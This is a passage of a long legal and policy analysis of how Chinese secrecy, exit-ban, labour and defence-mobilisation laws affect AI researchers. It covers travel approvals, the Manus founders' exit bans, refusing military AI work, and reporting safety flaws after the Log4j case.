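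The general duty of secrecy does apply. In *“4·15”全民国家安全教育日*, an official article for National Security Education Day, Ren (2026) writes that nobody is an "outsider" to secrecy. If the researcher finds the drone requirements on a shared drive, Article 47 requires them to act immediately to limit the leak and to report it promptly. The researcher may also have to build tools to detect leaks by users, because Article 34 obliges network operators to stop the transmission of suspected state secrets, keep records and report them. In serious cases, a company that fails to deal with a leak or cooperate with an investigation faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, and those directly responsible face fines of up to 100,000 yuan.

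**An engineer on the drone contract** is classified personnel, probably of the general rank. The engineer needs approval to attend a conference in Singapore, even to give a talk about unrelated work. A report comparing the model with the customer's requirements is a state secret until March 2035, but a general-purpose image loader is not. Describing the requirements to the chatbot researcher would be a leak, even though both work for the same company. The company would have to carry out a secrecy review before publishing a paper based on the project.

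The same engineer resigns at the end of December 2026 to join a robotics company. The drone company collects the engineer's documents, closes the accounts and sets a six-month cooling-off period, assuming Xie's figures still apply. Until the end of June 2027, the engineer cannot take a job or go abroad in breach of the secrecy rules. The robotics company may be on the old employer's list of forbidden workplaces, and the law gives the engineer no clear way to challenge that.

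These restrictions end in July 2027, but the engineer must keep the drone requirements secret until March 2035. The customer could extend the secrecy period before then. It would have to give written notice to the people permitted to read the requirements, and a former employee may no longer be one of them.

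## Travel controls on AI researchers and founders

The State Secrets Law requires only people in classified posts to get approval for foreign trips, which leaves out most AI staff. Since 2025, however, journalists have reported that Chinese officials restrict the travel of leading AI staff at private companies. None of the reports cites a published rule for these restrictions, and most of the details come from unnamed sources. Order No. 841 is public, but it covers formal exit bans and took effect long after the first reports.

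### From travel advice to approvals

DeepSeek staff began handing in their passports in March 2025, soon after the company's R1 model became famous, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. At about the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but had not banned such trips. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would leak technical information, that American companies would acquire valuable intellectual property, or that the United States would detain executives as a bargaining chip.

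In 2026 the advice became a requirement for some people. On 26 May Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad (reproduced in ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent*, 2026). The agencies had informed startup founders, researchers and executives, choosing them by their importance to the country, not simply by seniority or employer. Some private-sector engineers already had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need approval.

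Everything new in Bloomberg's report came from unnamed sources. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story, as Ghosh (2026) noted the same day in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*.

The evidence that private companies hold researchers' passports is weaker. The Next Web reports that top researchers at several private companies now have to surrender their passports, citing the same Bloomberg report. But Bloomberg's text, as ThePrint reproduces it, mentions the practice only at state-owned enterprises. It is therefore safer to treat DeepSeek as the only private company where journalists have reported it.

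On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that spouses and children of certain AI and semiconductor executives now also needed government approval even for short trips abroad, according to a summary by the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk (2026). The measures were not a complete ban, and it was unclear whether they covered the families of everyone under restriction. Officials planned to add more people over time. Bloomberg again relied on unnamed sources, two of whom said that agencies had already told several specialists to seek approval for relatives' trips, according to a Ukrainian summary on InternetUA (2026).

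The reports are consistent enough that some kind of approval system very probably exists. How many people are on the list, and how officials decide who is important enough to be added, are unknown.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that browses the internet and writes reports without step-by-step instructions. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, which had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, released it in March 2025. That summer the company rebranded itself as a Singapore business and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In December Meta announced that it was buying Manus and would close the startup's Chinese operations. Fortune (2026) reports that the Chinese authorities soon said they would review the deal and noted that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

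In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned two of Manus's founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* adds that they could still travel within the country.

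The Financial Times based its report of the exit bans on three unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. The evidence that the deal failed does not depend on unnamed sources. China blocked the deal in April on national security grounds, and in August Manus told users that it would delete some data created since 29 December, when Meta acquired the company. By 3 September Manus was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). It is unclear whether Xiao and Ji can now leave China. They could run the company from Beijing, so their return to running it does not show that they are free to travel.

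Beijing routinely stops people from leaving China while it considers investigating them, according to Fortune. The Manus bans fit that practice because they concerned a particular transaction and two people at the centre of it. The travel approvals required of AI staff are broader, since they apply to people nobody has accused of anything. Bloomberg's sources did not necessarily see the bans and the approvals as connected.

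Xiao and Ji were based in Singapore, but the authorities could stop them from leaving China because they had returned for a meeting.

### Exit bans under Order No. 841

Premier Li Qiang signed Order No. 841, a regulation of 19 articles that also covers travel warnings, visa applications and immigration agents. Article 4 gives three grounds for barring a Chinese citizen from leaving. They are set out here from Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), a bilingual copy of the first seven articles:

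| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| The person has served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years from the end of the penalty |
| The person has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | The relevant State Council department, or the government of the person's home province after an embassy or other body has verified the facts | 6 months to 3 years from the person's return to China |
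| The person has violated rules on export control, technology import and export or similar matters, and this may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry and other relevant State Council departments | Not specified |

The third ground matters most to AI staff. It requires both a violation and a possible danger to security, so a department cannot use it merely because it fears what an engineer might reveal abroad. But while the first ground requires an earlier penalty, the text of the third does not call for a fine or a court judgment before the ban. The commerce ministry can apparently decide for itself that an engineer broke the export rules and then bar the engineer from leaving.

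The second condition is easy to meet because "may endanger" requires only a risk of harm, as Hamamoto (2026) points out in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, a column by an export-control software vendor. The ban also has no stated maximum length, as the lawyer Zhou (2026) notes in *China's new exit and entry regulation*.

The phrase "or similar matters" (等规定) leaves the list of relevant rules open. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, expect the authorities to apply the Order together with data security rules in some cases. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded Chinese users' requests to Claude. If the list includes data security rules, an engineer who helped do this could face an exit ban as well as a fine.

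China's outbound investment rules, in force since 1 July 2026, also widen the range of possible violations. They restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad in ways that would transfer prohibited technology. A startup that moved its core team to Singapore, as Manus did, might now break those rules, and the people who organised the move could fall under Article 4.

Song and Guan conclude that the authorities may not stop a person from leaving solely because of the person's occupation or employer. That is clearly right about the third ground, which requires a violation. It is less reassuring about exit bans in general, because Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, which Song and Guan also quote, requires no violation. The provision lets a State Council department bar a citizen whose departure it thinks may endanger national security or interests. An official could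 cite what an engineer knows, which in practice may be hard to separate from the engineer's job.

#### Notice

Under Article 6, the authority that orders a ban must tell the person in writing about the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and how to challenge it. It need not do this if notice could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". Song and Guan write that the notice must come before the ban. Article 6 does not specify the timing, and Hamamoto thinks a person might learn of a ban only at the airport.

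The exception to written notice could easily cover most bans on AI staff, since authorities are likely to see a ban meant to protect technological security as a national security matter. People who receive no written notice also have little to challenge, because they may not know which department imposed the ban or what violation it alleges.

#### Use since September

As of 6 November 2026, Hamamoto had found no implementing rules and no reported case of a person barred under the technology ground. This is limited evidence, because it comes from one vendor's search and the authorities can keep a ban secret even from its target. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how China applies the rules only from actual cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

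A week before the Order took effect, the Cyberspace Administration tried to calm the public by writing online that the measures were for people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not for ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The statement matches the text of Article 4, but it does not explain why AI staff who have broken no rule need permission to travel.

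### The legal basis for the approvals

An approval requirement differs from an exit ban, in which an authority decides that a named person may not leave the country and border officers enforce the decision. A person subject to an approval requirement has to ask before every trip and cannot go if the request is not answered.

Song and Guan distinguish between employers' travel rules for public officials and formal exit bans. If an official travels without the employer's approval or fails to return a passport to the employer's safe, that is generally an internal matter. Border officers can stop the official only if a competent authority has formally imposed a ban and notified them. The same reasoning should apply to a private company's engineer. Even if an employer approves a trip, another authority can still impose a ban.

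Of the possible legal bases for these travel controls, only classified-personnel status openly provides for trip-by-trip approval. But that status depends on the post a person holds, while Bloomberg's sources describe a list of people whom officials consider important. According to The Next Web, the formal justification for holding passports is that researchers might see information that could count as a state or commercial secret. Access to commercial secrets does not make someone classified personnel, and the mere possibility of seeing a state secret doesn't either. The status also does not extend to a spouse or child.

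Under Article 33 of the Counter-Espionage Law, state security organs at provincial level or above can have suspected spies stopped at the border. The Ministry of State Security can also bar any Chinese citizen from leaving the country for a certain period if the person might endanger national security or cause major loss to national interests once abroad. This exit ban does not require suspicion of espionage or any other offence, so the ministry could plausibly apply it to a researcher who knows how to train a leading model.

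Article 33 therefore fits the apparent purpose of the approvals better than Order No. 841 does. But it lets the ministry bar an individual from leaving for a limited time, and does not create a standing duty to ask permission. The ministry could perhaps produce the same effect by barring a researcher for two years and lifting the ban for approved trips, but none of the reports describes this. The reports also refer to "government agencies" in general, whereas only the ministry can impose such a ban.

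Order No. 841 took effect in September, so it cannot be the basis for the approvals that Bloomberg reported in May. It is also a poor basis for later approvals because it requires a violation. Song and Guan write that it does not create a new exit-approval regime.

The reported restrictions are probably best described as instructions without a published basis. Officials seem to have told people individually, and The Next Web describes the passport arrangements as sometimes company policy and sometimes government guidance. Article 12(5) and Article 33 would still matter, because an official who gives an informal instruction can back it with a formal ban if the person tries to leave anyway.

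An engineer outside a classified post who travels without the approval that is reportedly required may therefore not be breaking any published rule. The engineer still risks a travel ban at short notice and trouble with an employer that wants to stay on good terms with the government. But complying also carries a risk, because a refusal need not come with the written reasons that Article 6 normally requires for a ban, which may leave the engineer with no decision to appeal.

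The legal basis for travel controls is weakest when they apply to researchers' families. Article 12(5) and Article 33 concern the danger from a particular person's own departure, and a researcher's young child does not have the technical knowledge that could make leaving dangerous. Neither provision makes a relative's travel depend on the researcher's importance. Officials may think that a researcher whose family stays in China is more likely to come back, but no article in these laws makes that a ground for keeping the family there.

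### Effects on an employee's choices

Engineers who want to work for a foreign company have a reason to leave China before they become prominent. Bloomberg makes this point, noting that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers. A junior engineer who is not on the list and has no classified post can still take a job abroad without exit approval under these laws. After leading a successful model, the same engineer might need permission even for a short trip abroad. Nothing in the reports suggests that people can find out in advance whether they are about to be added to the list.

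Moving to an overseas competitor can itself cause problems under Order No. 841. Song and Guan advise companies to review export controls, confidentiality and data transfers before an employee makes such a move. They recommend that key technical staff confirm whether their knowledge falls under export controls and keep a record of the check, which would help them show that no violation took place. However, an engineer who asks the employer also reveals the plan to leave, which is a serious drawback if the employer can tell the authorities.

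Article 3 of Order No. 841 lets immigration officers ask about a traveller's reasons for the trip and require documents and electronic data. Officers can refuse to let a traveller leave for giving false information. An engineer who describes a job interview as a holiday therefore gives them a ground for refusal that is unrelated to AI.

A listed researcher needs approval to travel to a conference, and approval that arrives after the event has the same effect as a refusal. The talk itself must not transfer controlled technology. Speaking by video from Hangzhou avoids the need for travel approval, but it may still transfer technology, because Song and Guan warn that remote access and oral communication could count as cross-border transfers. Presenting results that the company has already lawfully published should be much safer than answering detailed questions about training methods afterwards.

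An exit ban has no practical effect on someone already abroad until they return. Under the second ground in Article 4, the authorities can then stop a person from leaving again for up to three years, apparently without a conviction, if they decide that the person broke Chinese law abroad in a way that endangered national security and interests. A researcher who criticises a Chinese laboratory's safety practices at a public event in Paris would not obviously meet that test, but would have to trust officials to judge it fairly before visiting home. Accepting an invitation to a meeting in Beijing carries the same risk, as it did for the Manus founders.

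Having relatives in China makes it even harder for researchers to speak freely from abroad. If a spouse needs approval to travel, officials can delay a family reunion without accusing anybody of an offence. In *EU action needed to end China's exit bans targeting human rights defenders* (2026), Amnesty International describes the authorities using vague national security grounds to impose de facto exit bans on human rights defenders and their relatives. Those cases involve people whom the state has accused or convicted of national security crimes, so they are more serious than what an AI researcher would normally face. Bloomberg's sources describe the family approvals as a way to protect technology, and no report shows officials using them to punish a researcher for speaking. A researcher abroad whose children are still in Hangzhou would probably consider that risk anyway.

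## Refusing state or military AI work

Engineers who object to military work but want to stay in China need to know who is asking them to do it. For example, the chatbot researcher at the hypothetical Hangzhou company does not want to help drones recognise vehicles. The request could come from an intelligence officer, a security body that wants data, the researcher's manager, or the government during a defence mobilisation. In peacetime it is by far most likely to come from the manager, and refusing the manager normally puts the researcher's job at risk, not their freedom.

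| Who is asking | Main law | Whom it binds | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officer | National Intelligence Law, Article 14 | Company and individual | No stated penalty for declining; up to 15 days' detention for obstruction |
| Police or state security organ that needs data | Data Security Law, Article 35 | Company and individual | Fines for the company and for individuals directly responsible |
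| Employer with a military contract | Labour Contract Law | Individual, through the employment contract | Discipline or dismissal |
| Government, after a mobilisation decision | National Defence Mobilisation Law | Company and individual | Compulsion to perform the duty; prison in serious wartime cases |

### Intelligence officers and data demands

A military research institute that wants better drone software cannot make an Article 14 request because it is not an intelligence body. An intelligence officer would also struggle to describe writing that software as support for intelligence work. Military intelligence could more plausibly ask a researcher to help find ships in satellite images.

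A data demand is also poorly suited to getting weapons work done, because Article 35 covers handing data to the police and state security organs but doesn't cover training models. An army unit that wanted the company's street photographs for a targeting system would need a contract or some other legal basis.

### An employer's military contract

China's Labour Contract Law does not recognise moral objection as a reason to refuse work. The nearest provision, Article 32, protects employees who refuse orders to break safety rules or do dangerous work. Writing software is not dangerous in that sense, regardless of how the software is later used.

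The researcher has a better argument under the employment contract. Article 17 of the Labor Contract Law requires the contract to state the job, and Article 35 requires both sides to agree to changes in writing. If the contract describes the job as developing a consumer chatbot, a move to the drone team needs the researcher's consent. If it says only "algorithm engineer", the company can argue that the job hasn't changed. Even without consent, Chinese courts often let employers reassign staff when the business needs it, the pay stays about the same and the move is not a punishment. A transfer to a well-paid drone team would probably pass that test.

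The researcher should object early and in writing. Under a 2020 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, an agreed oral change to a contract is generally valid once the parties have carried it out for more than a month. Someone who works on the drone project for five weeks without objecting makes it easier for the company to show that they agreed to the change.

If the researcher still refuses, Article 39 lets the company dismiss them without notice or severance pay for a serious breach of its rules. The company must have consulted staff on those rules and made them known (Article 4). One polite refusal seems a weak ground for dismissal, but refusing several written instructions is a much stronger one. Article 40 allows dismissal with 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay in some other situations, including when an employee cannot do the job even after training or a transfer, or when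 a major change in circumstances has made the contract unworkable and the two sides cannot agree on a new one. Neither situation closely fits a capable engineer who objects to a project. A company that wants to avoid a dispute may prefer to negotiate a departure.

An employee who thinks a dismissal is unlawful has a year to apply for labour arbitration, where the employer has to prove its reasons. The employee can seek reinstatement or double the normal severance pay (Articles 48 and 87). Normal severance is one month's pay per year worked, but for high earners the law caps the monthly figure at three times the local average wage. For example, if a researcher earns 60,000 yuan a month, has worked for the employer for four years and lives in a city with an average monthly wage of 12,000 yuan, the cap is 36,000 yuan. Normal severance would be 144,000 yuan and the doubled amount 288,000 yuan,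 which is less than five months' salary.

The researcher can also resign. Article 37 requires 30 days' written notice, or three days' notice during probation, and does not require a reason or the employer's consent. A non-compete agreement can restrict where the researcher works next for up to two years, during which the employer must pay monthly compensation. The researcher may also have to repay part of the cost of any special training received in return for a promise to stay.

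Resigning becomes harder after the researcher joins the drone team, because people who leave a classified post enter a cooling-off period. Refusing is therefore easiest before the vetting and the secrecy pledge. If a candidate will not sign the pledge, the manager has good reason to choose someone else. By refusing early, the researcher also avoids learning secrets about the project and can explain the objection freely to an arbitrator.

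None of this lets the researcher control how the company uses their earlier work. The company normally owns software that its staff write as part of their jobs, so it can put the researcher's image-loading code into the drone product without transferring anyone. An employee who objects even to this indirect contribution would probably have to leave.

### How the military obtains AI

How much room an employer has to accommodate an objector depends partly on whether it chose to take the military work. Most of the evidence suggests that companies compete for military AI work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech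 Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US* reports that 1,560 organisations won at least one contract and 338 won repeatedly. More than three-quarters of the suppliers therefore appear only once in two years of notices, which looks more like a broad market than a system that assigns work to a few chosen companies.

Established defence companies still lead this market, but CSET finds that newer vendors and research institutions also play an important role. *China’s Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of the military's public requests for proposals from the same two years. The requests cover tools such as decision-support systems, software that improves sensors, and algorithms that combine data from several sources. A company that doesn't want to build a targeting aid can choose not to bid.

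The official policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to bring civilian technology into the armed forces, partly through encouragement. According to CSET, Beijing has encouraged the military and state-owned defence conglomerates to work more closely with the civilian sector.

These sources cannot rule out state pressure on companies. The military does not publish all its procurement, and public notices do not record private requests, such as a phone call from an official to the head of an AI company. A company that depends on the government for licences, subsidies or computing power may also feel that it has to bid. The evidence that companies compete for ordinary contracts is stronger than the evidence for any conclusion about the most sensitive projects at the leading laboratories.

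Military use of DeepSeek's models does not prove that DeepSeek agreed to it, because the company publishes its model weights and anyone can build a product on them. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* finds that private companies have won more of the military's DeepSeek-related procurement than state-owned enterprises have, but the winning bidder does not have to be DeepSeek. It also notes that military institutions are researching uses for the models and have begun some pilots. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a state arms manufacturer, had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek. An engineer at DeepSeek could have contributed to that vehicle even after refusing every military project.

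The evidence on Alibaba is more disputed. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave the Chinese military technical support for operations against American targets. Alibaba called the claims false. Even if the memo was right, an Alibaba engineer could not learn from it whether the company had volunteered the support or an official had insisted on it.

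### Limits that companies have set in public

Chinese companies can announce limits on military use, but these limits have had little effect on what users do. In October 2022 Unitree, a robot manufacturer in Hangzhou, joined Boston Dynamics and four other companies in pledging not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog that looked like a Unitree model carrying a rifle on its back at a joint exercise with Cambodia. Unitree has denied selling to the military, and a buyer could have got the robot elsewhere and added the gun.

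Unitree does not seem to have lost the leadership's favour by signing the pledge. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, attended Xi Jinping's meeting with leading private entrepreneurs in February 2025. But the pledge covered only weapons on robots, and the signatories said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence. An engineer who refused to build a navigation system for army supply robots could not rely on it.

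DJI, the world's largest drone manufacturer, suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, saying it wanted to help keep its drones out of combat. Both armies kept getting them through other sellers. The US Defense Department put DJI on its list of Chinese military companies in October 2022, and a federal judge upheld the listing in September 2025. The suspension is weak evidence that a company could refuse the Chinese military, because it concerned a foreign war and Beijing later said it also opposed the military use of civilian drones.

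DeepSeek once had a broader restriction than either company. The licence for some of its earlier models prohibited military use, but the company released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which contains no such restriction. An employee who joined because of the earlier terms had no legal right to make DeepSeek keep them.

### When mobilisation law applies

A defence mobilisation would make refusal much harder. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) reports that the revised National Defence Mobilisation Law has 14 chapters and 82 articles. The legislature adopted it on 28 August 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. Article 2 of the official text, published in the People's Daily (人民日报) notice *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), defines mobilisation as activity that turns economic and social strength into defence strength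 in response to a threat.

Article 12 of the National Defence Law gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to decide on general or partial mobilisation (China Daily, *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense*, 2020). Under Article 13 of the Mobilisation Law, the president then issues the mobilisation order. A city government or army unit that needs programmers therefore cannot start a mobilisation itself.

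Article 14 of the Mobilisation Law makes an exception for direct threats that require an immediate response. In these cases, the State Council and the Central Military Commission can take the necessary measures under the law first and report to the Standing Committee at the same time. The authorities might therefore act before the public sees a mobilisation order.

Mobilisation also does not require a declaration of war. In *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, Thorne (2024) told a US congressional commission that the system also covers non-war emergencies. Under Article 13, a threat to China's "development interests" can be enough. In the PLA Daily article *让安全与发展实现双向赋能*, Zhang Cong (2026), a scholar at the National Defence University, describes AI as one of the fields in which China now has such interests. A severe foreign embargo on AI chips might fit the wording, although mobilising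 the country over one would be a drastic step.

#### Peacetime duties

Under Article 10, citizens and organisations must complete mobilisation preparations in peacetime "in accordance with law". The law's more specific articles show what this can mean for an AI company:

- It must answer official surveys of resources that would be useful in a mobilisation (Article 26).
- If a product is on an official catalogue of important defence-related products, the company must design and make it to defence requirements (Articles 27 to 29).
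- If the company has taken on a military research or production task, it must keep the necessary technology, data and software, maintain a team of specialists and hold regular drills (Article 47).

The survey duty could affect an engineer who has never worked on a military product. Li Weihai, a law professor interviewed in Tong (2026), *筑牢国防动员的法治根基*, says mobilisation now extends to data support, network protection and the allocation of computing power. An official might therefore ask a chatbot company how many AI chips it has, and a manager might ask an engineer to count them.

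But Article 48 relies on market mechanisms to build military research capacity and has the state "encourage and support" organisations and individuals to take part. The peacetime duties mostly concern preparation by companies that already have a role, and none is a general duty to accept a new military contract.

The penalties in the April 2026 draft are the best evidence against this interpretation. Under Article 77 in NPC Observer's copy, if a company refuses or deliberately delays military procurement, governments can order it to correct itself, force it to perform its duties and fine it. Some other items in the draft expressly apply only after a mobilisation decision, but this one does not, so an official could use it against a company that turns down a peacetime order. Still, the wording more naturally covers companies that fail to carry out an order they already have a duty to fulfil,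 because the draft contains no separate peacetime duty to accept orders.

In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Hoffman interprets the same draft more broadly, arguing that AI developers are "directly accountable" to wartime mobilisation planning and that the law treats a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an asset the state can mobilise. This fits the emphasis on continuous preparation, which legislators strengthened in the final text by adding Article 8. The article directs the state to develop mobilisation forces in emerging fields, which Xu Kui, a professor at the National Defence University, told Tong include AI. Hoffman's argument is less convincing if it means that every AI developer already has a military task. Kimi K3 could be useful in a mobilisation even if its engineers have no present duty to adapt it for the army.

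#### After a mobilisation decision

Under Article 49, companies with military research tasks must then fulfil their contracts and any orders to expand production. Their suppliers of technology, data and software must give this work priority. Government departments must also organise other companies to provide technology and staff. The Hangzhou company could therefore have to lend engineers to a missile manufacturer even if it had never bid for a missile contract. Article 49 entitles companies to compensation for direct economic losses but has no provision for staff who object.

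The researcher could also receive a personal order, such as a call-up as a reservist. According to Xu, the revision widened the pool of potential recruits to include technical specialists who belong to the militia or have registered for military service. Once mobilisation begins, Article 37 requires people on the call-up list to get permission before leaving the place where they are registered. Anyone already away must return or wait where they are for orders.

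The other possibility is "defence service" (国防勤务), which covers supporting military operations, protecting against wartime disasters and helping to maintain public order. *China National Defense Mobilization law*, from the Indian think tank CPPR, reports that the adopted law applies this duty to men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55. The law exempts people who are ill, pregnant women and people whose work is indispensable in certain fields. The April draft removed the age limits for specialists with particular skills, so a retired AI researcher might be called up.

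The draft's list of exemptions does not mention moral or religious objections. The draft lets county-level governments exempt other people, so an objector could ask for an exemption, but an office trying to find programmers during a war seems unlikely to grant one. The draft also penalises companies that stop their staff from performing defence service, so a sympathetic employer could do little to protect the objector. Those who serve would keep their normal pay and benefits.

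Requisition is different because it takes property, not labour. Under the draft, the civilian resources that governments can requisition are facilities, equipment, premises and other materials. A server cluster clearly qualifies, but model weights are less certain because the law names data and software in its articles on military production, while the draft's definition does not. If the army took the servers and then needed someone to run them, it would have to use a contract, a call-up or defence service.

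The draft allowed only temporary requisition, while the adopted law also allows expropriation, which normally transfers ownership. Yangtse Evening Post (2026), in *国防动员人人有责*, describes a talk on the new law by a Nanjing district's mobilisation office. The office said that governments can take property only when reserves run short, must give the owner a receipt, must compensate for direct losses, and cannot take people's homes or household necessities. It also told residents that in peacetime they would mainly deal with preparation and education, and that defence service and call-ups come only after a mobilisation decision.

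#### Penalties for refusing

Under Article 76 of the draft, a county government would first order a person who refuses a call-up or defence service to comply by a deadline. If the person still refused, the government would force them to perform the duty, though the draft does not specify how officials would compel competent software work. The 2010 law used the same two steps, so the final law probably keeps something close to them.

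The Criminal Law is more threatening, but several of its relevant offences apply only in wartime and only in serious cases:

| Article | Conduct in wartime | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 376 | A reservist refuses or evades a call-up or military training | 3 years |
| 376 | Another citizen refuses or evades military service | 2 years |
| 380 | A company refuses or deliberately delays a military order | 5 years for those directly responsible, or more than 5 if the consequences are serious |
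| 381 | A person refuses a military requisition or expropriation | 3 years |

Article 380 is aimed mainly at managers who turn down the order. An engineer whose refusal stops the delivery could perhaps also count as directly responsible, especially if nobody else understands the system. The scope of "wartime" is unclear. Article 451 of the Criminal Law defines it for the chapter on crimes by military personnel, but these offences are in a different chapter. A mobilisation for an emergency short of war might therefore not count.

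### Evidence of punishment

It is unknown how many Chinese AI employees have refused military work or what happened to them. CSET's award notices identify suppliers but do not name employees who asked to stay off a project.

If a company punished an employee for refusing, the case would probably look like an ordinary labour dispute. The company might cite poor performance to dismiss the employee, or pay them to leave quietly. Arbitration bodies publish few decisions, so even a thorough search that found no cases would be weak evidence that employees can refuse without losing their jobs. It would be somewhat better evidence that the authorities do not routinely prosecute people for refusing, because the state would have a reason to publicise some prosecutions as a warning. It would not show how the authorities would treat refusals in a war.

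A colleague who has already asked to stay off a military project can probably tell an engineer more about how their company would react than any published record can.

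## Disclosing a safety problem

Engineers who refuse military work mainly risk losing their jobs, but those who tell outsiders that an AI system is dangerous may also violate rules on trade secrets, software vulnerabilities or state secrets, some of which carry prison sentences. The closest documented precedent involved ordinary software. In 2021 an Alibaba Cloud employee privately reported a serious flaw to the people who could fix it, and a Chinese ministry then penalised the company for not telling the ministry sooner.

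### The Log4j case

Log4j is a free program that records what other software is doing. Developers had built it into thousands of products before Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found that attackers could use it to run their own code on other people's machines. These are the main dates, most of them from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the report of a US government inquiry:

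- 24 November 2021: Chen emails the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j, with a description of the flaw and a working demonstration.
- 9 December: Chen warns Apache that people are discussing the flaw on WeChat.
- 10 December: Apache releases a fix.
- 13 December: Alibaba informs China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.
- 22 December: Chinese media report that the ministry has suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months.

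The ministry had heard about the flaw before Alibaba contacted it. A third party told the ministry on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*.

The partnership was a platform for sharing information about cyber threats. The ministry planned to reassess it after six months in light of the company's internal reforms, according to Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud*. Membership is official recognition that a company is good at spotting threats, as the South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug* explains, so Alibaba could have lost some business because of the suspension. (Alibaba owns the newspaper.) None of these accounts mentions a fine, or any penalty for Chen.

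The legal basis is unclear. The ministry published no statement, and it did not answer when the Cyber Safety Review Board asked about a sanction. It may have relied on its partnership contract with Alibaba Cloud or on rules on software vulnerabilities that had taken effect on 1 September 2021, less than three months before Chen's email. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) reports that an anonymous source considered the contract more likely.

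Article 7 of those rules gives the provider of a "network product", which includes software, two days to send the ministry the details of a flaw. If the flaw is in a component that somebody else makes, the provider must also tell that maker immediately. Alibaba told the ministry 19 days after Chen's email, which was too late if the deadline applied. Whether it applied is debatable, because Apache provides Log4j. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) interprets the duty as covering flaws in products that a company uses as well as those it makes. This is plausible for a company whose own products contain the faulty component, but the text does not settle the question. Chen had no such deadline as an individual, because Article 10 only encourages people who find flaws to report them to official databases.

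The rules do not require a company to tell the government first, although some headlines said that Alibaba's offence was failing to do so. If anything, they put the maker first, since a company must tell the maker "immediately" and has two days to tell the ministry.

Article 9(7) prohibits people who look for flaws from giving unpublished details to organisations or individuals abroad, except the product's provider. Chen's email to Apache therefore seems to have been lawful, but the same email to an American security researcher would not have been. Article 9 also prohibits publishing a flaw before a fix is available unless the ministry and the police agree, releasing tools for exploiting it, and deliberately exaggerating the danger. During major national events, researchers need police permission to publish at all.

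Robert Silvers, who chaired the American inquiry, told CyberScoop that Alibaba "did the right thing" and was probably punished. Both statements are fair, but the reported complaint was that the ministry learned of the problem late, not that Alibaba had told someone abroad. The case is stronger evidence of a duty to keep the government informed than of a ban on warning people abroad.

The punishment could still have discouraged other researchers. Scott and colleagues found little fall in Chinese reports of flaws that they could attribute to the rules. The largest fall was at Microsoft, which credited the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 with 691 reports in the earlier period and 11 in the later one. But that fall began in July 2020, a year before China published the rules and a month after the United States put trade restrictions on Qihoo 360. The study came out in September 2022, so it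 would have missed slower effects.

### Four findings and four audiences

At the hypothetical Hangzhou company, the chatbot researcher or the drone engineer might find a safety problem and tell someone about it without the company's permission. The likely consequences depend on the kind of finding and on who hears it:

| Finding | Company management | Chinese regulator | Chinese public | Foreign researcher or journalist |
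|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of a released model | Lawful | Lawful; users have a right to complain under the 2023 generative AI rules | Trade-secret law should not apply if users can reproduce the behaviour. Uncertain: police might call the claim a rumour | As for the Chinese public. Uncertain if the subject touches national security |
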